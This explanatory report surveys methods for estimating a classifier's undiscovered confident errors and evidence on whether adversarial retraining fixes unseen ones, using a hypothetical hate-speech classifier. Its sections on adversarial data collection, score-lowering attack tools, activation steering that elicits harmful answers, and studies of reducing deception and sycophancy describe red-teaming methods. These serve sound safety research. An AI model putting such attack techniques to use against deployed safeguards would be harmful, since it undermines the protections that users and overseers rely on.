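Good–Turing assumes that every check is a random draw with the same odds. Many fuzzers break this assumption by design, because they build new inputs from old ones that reached new code. Böhme ran one such fuzzer, AFL, on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates were still fairly accurate. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the usual estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk for such fuzzers. An engineer who stopped when the estimate reached her target might have needed to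 test for orders of magnitude longer.

They call the cause adaptive bias. As the fuzzer learns, its chance of reaching a particular error goes up, so its past results understate its chance of finding an error with the next input. A bandit search of the firm's pool would have a similar problem. After finding one page of abuse about dwarves, it draws more pages from the same region, so a kind of error seen once is soon seen five times. If this happened with all seven kinds seen only once, the Good–Turing estimate would drop to zero, although the search would have provided no information about the regions it hadn't visited.

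*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, February 2026) describes a planned test of a possible remedy and reports no results. Earlier researchers had suggested that adaptive bias becomes negligible once the number of kinds seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. The study will compare adaptive fuzzers with random ones at that point, and will also use artificial programs in which the correct total is known.

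The estimate can also be too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an invented example in which the hundredth test of a program enters a long stretch of new code. The number of code elements seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so Good–Turing estimates a probability of 10.21, although a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one such element. There are only 3, so the estimate becomes 3%. On eight real programs, the median error of this method was a fifth of Good–Turing's. The firm would need the same correction if its reviewer gave pages several tags. Seven tags seen once might all come from three strange pages, and the estimate should then be 0.6% instead of 1.4%.

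### Two searchers and their overlap

Capture–recapture needs no random sample, only two searches that are independent of each other. Ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later see how many of a second catch have marks. Suppose two of the firm's testers search separately. One finds 30 kinds of error and the other finds 24, and 12 kinds are on both lists. The second tester found 12 of the first tester's 30, or 40%. If she also found 40% of all the kinds that exist, then her 24 are 40% of the total:

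total = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

Together they found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 kinds, so about 18 remain. Chance alone makes this estimate imprecise. If there are 60 kinds, an overlap of 10 or 14 would be quite ordinary, and the estimate would then be 28 or 11 remaining kinds.

A more serious problem is that some kinds of error are easier than others for every tester to find. Suppose there are 100 kinds, 40 easy and 60 hard. Each tester, working independently, has a 70% chance of finding each easy kind and a 5% chance of finding each hard one.

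| | Easy kinds | Hard kinds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exist | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Found by each tester, on average | 28 | 3 | 31 |
| Found by both, on average | 19.6 | 0.15 | 19.75 |

The formula gives 31 × 31 / 19.75, or about 49 kinds. The testers have found 42, so the firm would conclude that 7 remain when 58 do. In general, if p and q are the two testers' chances of finding a kind, the estimate is close to (sum of p) × (sum of q) / (sum of p × q) over all kinds. It is too low whenever the kinds that one tester finds easily are also easy for the other. This will happen with people who look for the same things, as many CATS4ML participants looked for birds, and with two language models that share blind spots. The estimate is too high if the testers divide the topics between them, because their lists then hardly overlap.

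According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers adopted capture–recapture in 1992 for inspections, in which several people read the same document or code and list its faults. Tests mostly confirm that the estimates are too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial. So if a firm has two testers and the method estimates that 18 errors remain, the true number is probably at least 18.

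According to a review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, most evaluations recommend a version called Mh-JK, which allows some faults to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it adds the number of faults found by k inspectors to (k − 1)/k times the number found by only one of them. Four testers like the ones above would find about 51 kinds, of which 13 would be on only one list, so the estimate would be 51 + 0.75 × 13, or about 61, which is better than 49 but still far from 100. Ahrefors and colleagues also noted that there was little experience of using these methods in practice.

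Another remedy is to correct the estimate using experience from earlier inspections. *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections* (Runeson and Wohlin, 1998) found that such a correction helped significantly in an experiment with C code. But *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) tried to calibrate the models using their errors in other inspections and found both theoretical and empirical limits to this approach. The firm would have even less basis for such a correction, because it doesn't know the true number of blind spots for any past search.

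### Forecasting failures from near misses

Good–Turing and capture–recapture both need some errors to start from. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to make forecasts before any failure has occurred. A language model usually answers the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that has never produced a harmful answer may still have, say, a one in 10,000 chance of doing so. They estimate this chance p for every prompt in a sample and then extrapolate:

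1. They take the ten prompts with the highest chances.
2. They convert each chance into a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. They fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of how rare such prompts are in the sample.
4. They extend the line to much rarer prompts.

A straight line here means −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is one half, and the last two rows are forecasts.

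| Riskiest prompt in | −log₁₀ p | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 32% |

The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. Jones and colleagues tested it with up to 100,000 prompts asking for help with each of 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true chance. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a normal curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

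They also forecast how often a prompt's chance of producing a given output would exceed a threshold between 0.1 and 0.9, which is close to counting confident errors. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, compared with a factor of 2,000 or more for forecasts based on the normal curve. Most of the tests used models from 2024 and measured the chance of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little computation.

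*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of a range of harmful answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. The method alters the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weights each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. The estimates also show that a forecast can depend heavily on the wording of the prompts. For one harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, the riskiest of 25 rewordings raised the chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

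Angell and colleagues then used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to accurately predict the worst cases among the other 70%. This test is easier than it sounds because they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both groups, and because the larger group was little more than twice the size of the smaller.

The firm could apply Jones and colleagues' idea to 1,000 pages it already knows are hateful, recording the probability that the classifier gives to "benign" for each. Even if none exceeded 0.9, the ten highest might show how many more pages the firm would have to check to find one that did. But this works only if confident errors continue a trend visible in the sample. A thousand photographs of black dogs would include few that the classifier almost labels as cats, and nothing in them would suggest that a white dog gets a score of 0.97 for "cat".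 Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a sample may be too small to capture the extremes, and they did not test cases where users' prompts differ from those in the sample.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a narrower problem where they could measure the right answer. They estimated how often a small language model would produce a particular next token on random inputs generated by fixed rules. They used about 4 billion inputs to measure the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could then use only about 65,000 runs of the model, too few to see most of these outputs even once.

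Two of the methods search for inputs that make the token more likely, then weight the results to correct for the search, much as active testing does. Another method splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,000 real samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. The search methods were the most accurate, followed by the pairing method. A simple normal curve was barely better than always guessing the same number.

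Wu and Hilton tested models with at most four layers and adjusted every method's raw estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens, which a firm wouldn't have. Still, they make a good case for methods that don't depend on finding an example. If a program scrambles its input with a secure hash function, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but the output's probability is easy to work out by treating the result as random.

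The main obstacle for the firm is that Wu and Hilton's methods need a computer to recognise the rare event, but recognising a confident error takes a person who knows the true label. The methods could work on templates, where the tester fixes the label in advance. With long enough word lists, a template for negative sentences might produce billions of them, and the firm could estimate how many the classifier would confidently label positive.

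### When are two errors of the same kind?

Good–Turing and capture–recapture count kinds of error, so somebody has to decide what a kind is. Suppose that, of the 25 errors in the first example, the seven that are the only ones of their kind are abuse about dwarves, data miners and five other groups that the training data left out.

| How the reviewer groups the errors | Kinds seen once | Good–Turing estimate |
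|---|---|---|
| Every page is its own kind | 25 | 5% |
| One kind for each group of people | 7 | 1.4% |
| One kind for all groups missing from the training data | 0 | 0 |

All three groupings are defensible, and the classifier and the pages are the same in each. Capture–recapture is just as sensitive to judgements about which errors are the same kind. If the person comparing the two testers' lists misses 4 of the 12 matches, the overlap falls to 8, the estimated total rises from 60 kinds to 90, and the estimated number still to be found rises from 18 to 44.

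Ordinary software has natural units for counting errors, such as a line of code or the place where a program crashes, but classifiers don't. Grouping errors automatically, as *DeepGD* does, makes the count repeatable, but the number of groups still depends on the chosen features and settings. Johnson and colleagues also found that people don't reliably agree on what a group of errors has in common.

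Forecasts from near misses avoid counting kinds of error, but they require a similar decision about which outputs count as the same behaviour. Jones and colleagues point out that a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many different sentences, so the probability of one specific sentence understates the probability of the behaviour.

The firm should write its grouping rule before the search, for the same reason it should decide in advance whose label counts. It should also calculate the estimate under a coarser and a finer rule. If the results are 0 and 5%, as in the table, the estimate depends more on the rule than on the classifier.

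### Have researchers tested these estimates on classifiers?

None of these studies compares its estimates with a known total of a classifier's confident errors. Roos, Grünwald and colleagues come closest in theory. They use a bound on the unseen share to limit how far a classifier's error rate on cases absent from its training data can differ from its overall error rate. But this limit covers errors at any confidence and doesn't count kinds of error. The evidence on how accurate such estimates are comes from fuzzers, software inspections and the outputs of language models, and may not carry over to the firm's pages.

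The firm can test a Good–Turing estimate by drawing another 500 random pages. If the 1.4% is right, about 7 of them should be errors of kinds that the first 500 didn't contain, though chance could easily make it 3 or 12. The same reviewer should sort both samples by the same rule, preferably without knowing which sample a page came from.

The firm could test capture–recapture by planting a known number of weaknesses in a copy of the classifier, as Sharifi Noorian and colleagues did, and comparing that number with the estimate from the overlap between testers' findings. Planted weaknesses are probably easier to find than natural ones, so an estimate that is too low even for them would be a clear warning that the method undercounts natural ones.

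## Does training on the errors people found prevent the ones they missed?

Training a classifier on errors people have found usually corrects new errors of the same kind. There is much less evidence that it corrects kinds of errors nobody found. In a randomized experiment on question answering, models trained on questions people had written to fool a model did better on other such questions but usually worse on ordinary ones. Repeating the search and the training many times worked better, though mostly on texts like the ones people had searched.

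### What can a repaired classifier be tested on?

Suppose the advertising firm's search has turned up 200 pages of abuse about dwarves that the classifier confidently labelled benign. Developers correct the labels and fine-tune the classifier on these pages, which means continuing its training with the new data. They can then test it on:

- the 200 pages themselves
- new pages of abuse about dwarves
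- errors that a fresh search of the repaired classifier turns up
- ordinary pages from the firm's traffic

A good result on the 200 pages is almost no evidence that the classifier will avoid other errors, because it can memorise those pages. New pages about dwarves are a better test, but they don't test whether the classifier still misses abuse about data miners. A fresh search might find such errors if somebody thinks to look for them. Ordinary pages include every kind of error at its natural frequency, but a small sample will probably contain no confident errors.

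A repair can succeed on new pages about dwarves for different reasons. The classifier may have learned the general rule it was missing, that contempt for any group is hateful. It may have learned only to associate a feature of the test pages, such as the word "dwarves", with hate. Or the training may have shifted its decision boundary, so that it labels more pages of every sort hateful.

| What changed | New abuse of dwarves | Abuse of data miners | Harmless pages |
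|---|---|---|---|
| It learned the cause | Caught | Caught | No change |
| It learned a marker | Caught | Missed | False alarms about "Snow White" |
| Its boundary shifted | Mostly caught | Sometimes caught | More false alarms everywhere |

A real repair may do some of each. The second column looks much the same in all three cases, so a developer who tests only on new abuse of dwarves can't tell them apart.

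### A small dose of the test

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, gave trained models a small number of examples from a challenge set, a collection of inputs designed to make models fail. They then measured accuracy on other examples from the challenge set and on the ordinary test set. They describe three possible outcomes:

- The model catches up on the challenge set and stays accurate on ordinary inputs. Its original training data probably lacked such cases.
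- Neither accuracy changes, which suggests that this type of model can't learn the task from such examples.
- Accuracy on ordinary inputs falls, whatever happens on the challenge set.

They tried six challenge sets. Five are for natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The sixth, Adversarial SQuAD, contains questions about passages.

| Challenge set | How it was made | Result of fine-tuning |
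|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second sentence | Gap nearly closed, no loss elsewhere |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | Gap nearly closed, no loss elsewhere |
| Spelling errors | Words misspelled | Little change |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | Little change |
| Numerical reasoning | Sentence pairs about quantities | Gap closed, ordinary accuracy fell |
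| Adversarial SQuAD | Misleading sentence added to the end of the passage | Over 60% of the gap closed, ordinary accuracy fell |

For word overlap and negation, one model closed more than 90% of the gap with only 100 examples, which is less than 0.03% of its original training data. A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 sentence pairs, and Liu and colleagues found a simpler explanation for the numerical result. In 35% of the examples the second sentence contains "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those have the same label. Three simple rules of this sort correctly label more than 80% of the set. In Adversarial SQuAD the misleading sentence always comes last, so a model can learn to ignore the last sentence. In both cases the models probably learned to rely on these patterns, which made them do worse on ordinary inputs.

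Both successes are open to doubt because every example of word overlap contains the same four words. A model that had learned only to skip those words would score as well as one that had learned to handle empty additions in general. Testing with a different phrase, such as "and water is wet", would help separate the two explanations.

Later work found similar drawbacks. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) trained models on 100 to 300 altered examples of claims about tables, and reports that they improved on the altered examples but did worse on the original tests. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) addresses the concern that fine-tuning teaches a question-answering model the quirks of the challenge set, and proposes changes to the method.

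### Are trick questions better training data?

People built these challenge sets by applying fixed changes to existing text. The firm's searchers write or find whatever they think will fool the classifier, which should make the training data more varied. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such data is better than data collected in the usual way.

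In the study, 741 workers wrote questions about 10,000 short Wikipedia passages. They were randomly assigned to try to fool BERT, try to fool another language model called ELECTRA, or write questions without seeing any model. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions, and those trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong. The work took seven months and cost about $50,000.

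The researchers then built three training sets of equal size from the same passages. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the questions people wrote while trying to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded. The third contained questions written by people who saw no model. The table gives the percentage of test questions that RoBERTa answered exactly right after training on each set.

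| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a sample of all attempts | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ones that fooled BERT | 49.2 | 48.0 | 42.9 |
| Older ones written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| New ordinary ones | 67.9 | 72.5 | 74.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |

Training on trick questions improved performance on trick questions, including some that other people had written for an earlier project. It usually reduced performance on the 12 existing datasets the researchers tried, three of which are in the table. DROP is the exception, and its makers also collected it by trying to fool a model.

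The firm would add the errors to its existing training data, and Kaushik and colleagues tried that too. RoBERTa got 61.9% of the SQuAD questions right when trained on the original data alone. Adding questions that had fooled BERT lowered this to 58.2%, while adding the same number of ordinary questions raised it to 66.6%.

Confirmed errors were also usually worse training data than a random sample of attempts. This may be because they underrepresent the questions a classifier finds easy. BERT was apparently good at dates, so only 50 of the roughly 1,130 questions that fooled it began with "when", compared with 148 of the ordinary ones. Wrong answer keys may also be more common among the apparent errors, since other workers checked only about 20% of the questions. Either way, the firm should keep the pages that its searchers submitted and the classifier got right, since they may be useful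 for training.

### Training on descriptions of the errors

Developers can also train on new examples written from a description of a blind spot. In the experiments by Lippmann and colleagues described earlier, adding such texts written by people reduced confident errors by an average of 14.10% for BERT and 17.45% for Llama 2. Adding the same number of found errors with their correct labels reduced them by only 11.10% for BERT and 7.08% for Llama 2. The descriptions therefore helped, at least for Llama 2.

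To count these errors, the researchers used two programs that replaced or misspelled words in texts to make the model change its label. They counted the resulting mistakes that the model made with a confidence of at least 0.65. They ran a new search on the repaired model, but with the same programs that had found the original errors, so both searches could miss errors that people would encounter in unaltered text.

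Results also varied widely. On the task of recognising sentences with the same meaning, human-written texts reduced BERT's confident errors from 952 to 418. On a question-answering inference task, they increased them from 1,923 to 2,028, apparently because several participants had misunderstood the task. The human work cost $1,072, compared with $46 for the equivalent work by GPT-3.5.

Accuracy on unaltered texts changed by no more than about one percentage point, as Lippmann and colleagues report, but it fell in 22 of the 24 comparisons, counting both human-written and machine-written texts. A small drop can matter when the gain is also small. In one test of Llama 2, the repair removed 28 confident errors on altered texts but lowered accuracy on 5,463 ordinary texts by 0.99 points, adding about 54 errors of any confidence level.

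In a preliminary study, researchers deliberately created blind spots in a small network by removing film reviews containing chosen positive or negative words from its training data. They then wrote accurate descriptions of what was missing. Retraining reduced confident errors by 74% to 81%. It also reduced them by 55% in a network without these deliberate gaps, so part of the improvement depended little on the descriptions of those particular gaps.

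The attacking program could still change the network's label almost as often as before. For one of the planted versions, it succeeded in 73% of texts, compared with 75% before. The network was therefore still making most of the errors, but with less confidence. The lower confidence would help the firm because its reviewer would see these pages, though the reviewer's workload would grow. It doesn't mean that the classifier has learned to recognise the pages.

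### Searching again after each repair

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran three rounds of error search and retraining on natural language inference. A worker received a passage and a target label, such as "definitely correct", and tried to write a sentence that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. The worker saw the model's probabilities after each attempt. Other workers had to confirm every apparent error. The researchers then trained the next round's model on the new sentences, including those the previous model had classified correctly.

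| Round | Model under attack | Sentences confirmed as errors | Average tries per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.33% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa, trained on round 1 | 8.07% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa, trained on rounds 1 and 2 | 8.60% | 6.4 |

These are hit rates, not error rates in ordinary use. The large drop after round 1 is probably due partly to the researchers replacing BERT with the stronger RoBERTa and training it on an additional dataset. The best comparison is between rounds 2 and 3 on Wikipedia passages, the only source used in the first two rounds. The rate on those passages fell from 8.07% to 6.92%, a modest improvement given about 45,000 new training sentences.

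Nie and colleagues also report how much one round's data helps with the next round's errors. The BERT results are the easiest to interpret because workers attacked BERT only in round 1. Guessing would score 33%.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 errors | Round 2 errors | Round 3 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
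| Plus all three | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

Training on round 1 raised accuracy on round 2's errors by 3.7 points, and adding round 2's own data raised it by another 12.6. On round 3's errors, data from the earlier rounds added 4.6 points and round 3's own data added another 12.7. The comparison somewhat understates the benefit of the repairs, since any error they had already prevented could not have entered a later test. It is still realistic, because the errors a developer faces after a repair are ones that the earlier training data does little to fix.

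Part of the improvement came from learning how particular people write. Nie and colleagues kept all sentences by some workers out of the training data. Training on all three rounds raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 20.9 points on the full test, but by 16.0 points on sentences from these workers. They call the difference negligible, though it is almost a quarter of the gain.

They then tried RoBERTa on tests like those Liu and colleagues had used, each aimed at a weakness that others had already named. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning and from 81.6% to 85.9% on antonyms. It changed by half a point or less on negation, word overlap, sentence length and spelling. Numbers and quantities had featured in 38% of the errors analysed from round 1 and 32% of those from round 2, so the largest gain came where people had found many errors. Even this gain is hard to interpret, because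 three rules are enough to pass the numerical test.

The repairs did no harm on ordinary data, where RoBERTa's accuracy changed by less than half a point. Kaushik and colleagues got different results, perhaps because Nie's team kept several times as much ordinary data in the training set and also trained on failed attempts.

### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Three rounds may be too few to cover the ways a model can fail. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds but limited the task to ten paragraphs. One group of workers wrote sentences to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third wrote without a model. Each group wrote 11,000 sentences.

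The test set was independent of all three groups. Experts in the field wrote 1,000 sentences about the same paragraphs without using a model, and the researchers removed 21 on which ordinary readers often disagreed with the intended label. Training on data written without a model gave the best results for the first four rounds. By round 20, the model trained on attacks against a changing model was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% for people, and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on data written without a model.

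This is better evidence for repair than a test on more trick sentences, because nobody chose the expert sentences for having fooled a model. The advantage was smaller when the researchers trained a different model, ALBERT, on the same data. It reached 85.8% with the attack data and 83.1% with the ordinary data, so the attack data led to about 16% fewer errors. Each attack sentence also cost about twice as much to collect.

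The improvement did not extend to other texts. On two existing tests with different passages, the models from all three groups did about as well as the model they started from. Wallace and colleagues had collected about 700 training sentences for each paragraph. An advertising firm can't do that for every web page, so it would need training on one topic to improve its model on others, and this experiment showed no sign of this.

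### Why a longer search is not a lower error rate

When a model gets harder to fool, developers may conclude that it has become more reliable. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured both how hard their classifier was to fool and how reliable it was. The classifier reads part of a story and a proposed next sentence, which it should reject if a character is injured in it. During training, an attacker succeeded by writing a sentence that did describe an injury but that the classifier gave less than a 5% chance of describing one, so each success was a confident error.

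The training data included 1,492 examples that contractors wrote by hand, 12,514 automatic paraphrases of such examples, and 4,904 that contractors wrote with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Each time the researchers added these examples, they removed an equal number of ordinary ones, so every version of the classifier trained on the same amount of data.

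| | Before training on attacks | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find an error with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find an error without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injurious sentences missed, out of 2,447 in ordinary data | 2 | 2 |

After the training, the search for errors took twice as long, but the number of errors in about 100,000 ordinary examples didn't change. The training may still have affected ordinary inputs, because the test could not have detected even a halving of the error rate. Two misses out of 2,447 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.01% and 0.3%.

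An invented example shows how far the two measures can differ. Suppose the firm's classifier misses 1,000 hateful pages a day, 20 of them about dwarves and 980 in coded language that searchers rarely think of. Searching for both at once, they find an error about dwarves every 25 minutes on average and a coded one every 100 minutes, or one error every 20 minutes overall.

| Repair | Average time to find an error | Missed pages a day |
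|---|---|---|
| None | 20 minutes | 1,000 |
| Abuse about dwarves | 100 minutes | 980 |
| Coded abuse | 25 minutes | 20 |

Fixing the errors about dwarves makes the search take five times as long but prevents only 2% of the missed pages, whereas fixing the errors on coded abuse prevents 98% of them and hardly changes the search time. Search time measures how common errors are among the inputs that searchers think of, and traffic contains a different mix of inputs.

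The results of a search also depend on who is searching and whether they have the tool. The tool reduced the time to find an error in the same repaired classifier from 44 minutes to 26. When Ziegler and colleagues attacked the classifier themselves, they found more blatant errors than the contractors had, partly because they used different strategies. A long search by one group is therefore weak evidence about what another group would find.

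The most informative result is that the examples fooling the final classifier also fooled the earlier versions nearly as often. Most of these weaknesses had therefore been there from the start rather than being created by the training, and nearly 19,000 training examples based on attacks had failed to remove them. The remaining errors did seem somewhat milder, but this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier.

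The low miss rate on ordinary inputs came largely from a strict threshold, which deliberately shifted the boundary. The classifier accepted a sentence only if its injury score was below about 0.2%, so it rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. This does little harm to a story generator, which can write another sentence, but the firm would lose the advertising space on every harmless page it rejected.

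### How far do the repairs reach?

None of these studies relies on the found errors themselves to judge a repair. The table sorts their results by the other three tests.

| Study | New errors of the same kind | Fresh search | Ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Better on four sets of six | Not tried | Worse after two of six |
| Kaushik and colleagues | Better | Not tried | Usually worse |
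| Lippmann and colleagues, human-written texts | Not measured separately | Fewer confident errors in 11 tests of 12 | Slightly worse |
| Nie and colleagues | Better | Fewer errors, but the model also changed | No real change |
| Wallace and colleagues | Better | Fewer errors | Better on the same paragraphs, no change on others |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Better | Took twice as long | No measurable change |

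Every study with a fresh search found the repaired model harder to fool, and ordinary accuracy need not suffer if developers keep enough ordinary data. Wallace's expert test also suggests that many rounds of search and retraining can fix errors that no searcher had found. An optimistic reading is that the disappointing results come from stopping too early. AdaTest's repair loop fits this view, since it needed several rounds before its repairs stopped causing errors on other topics.

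A pessimist would reply that the benefits extend only to inputs similar to those people have already tried. They were largest for numerical reasoning in Nie's experiment and limited to the ten paragraphs in Wallace's, and the errors left in Ziegler's classifier had survived every round. With more rounds, the same people might just search the same kinds of inputs more thoroughly.

The evidence so far suggests that training on the errors people found does not prevent errors of other kinds. How much two errors differ depends on their causes. If a classifier has learned that only black animals are dogs, training it on photographs of white dogs would probably fix many of its errors on brown dogs too, because the photographs contradict that rule. Abuse about dwarves, however, contradicts nothing that a classifier has learned about data miners. Developers can better guess which other errors the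 training will fix if they know why an error occurred than if they know only how many errors they trained on.

These experiments also used models that are small by 2026 standards. A more capable model might be better at learning the cause from a few examples, but we can't tell from these results.

### Holding out a whole kind of error

A direct way to test this would be to leave one kind of error out of the repair and check whether it still becomes less common. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) comes close to this. It describes AI systems that devise training methods and data to reduce ten unwanted behaviours in a language model, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the systems had not trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as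 large. These methods did better than those from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

A held-out benchmark makes it less likely that the model has only learned the quirks of particular tests. But the paper's main claims are about reducing the behaviours that each repair targeted. It would show that a repair prevents undiscovered failures only if training against one failure, such as deception, also reduced others, such as sycophancy, and the abstract doesn't claim this. The title also limits the paper to "well-characterized" failures, all ten of which public benchmarks already measure, unlike the firm's undiscovered blind spots.

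*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research by AI systems could contain systematic errors that both people and the systems overlook, leaving everyone wrongly confident that a problem is solved. Repairing a classifier could fail in the same way if one language model suggested the kinds of error and wrote both the training examples and the test.

The firm could run a hold-out test with the errors it already has. If its reviewer has sorted them into 11 kinds, developers can train on ten, test on the eleventh, and repeat this with each kind left out in turn. They should also train a copy of the classifier on the same number of ordinary pages, because extra data of any sort may help. In the AdaVision experiment, ordinary pictures produced about half of the gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier confidently misses 80% of new pages of the left-out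 kind before any extra training, 60% after training on the other ten kinds, and 70% after training on ordinary pages. Then only ten of the 20 points of improvement come from using known errors rather than ordinary pages.

This test probably overstates how well the repair works. Searchers found all 11 kinds of error, and the kinds that every searcher missed may be less like these 11 than the 11 are like one another. Developers also have to decide what counts as a separate kind. If they treat abuse about dwarves and abuse about elves as different kinds, a classifier could pass by learning vocabulary that the two share. The firm can make the test harder by having different people find the training errors and the test errors, and by leaving whole groups of related kinds out of the training data.
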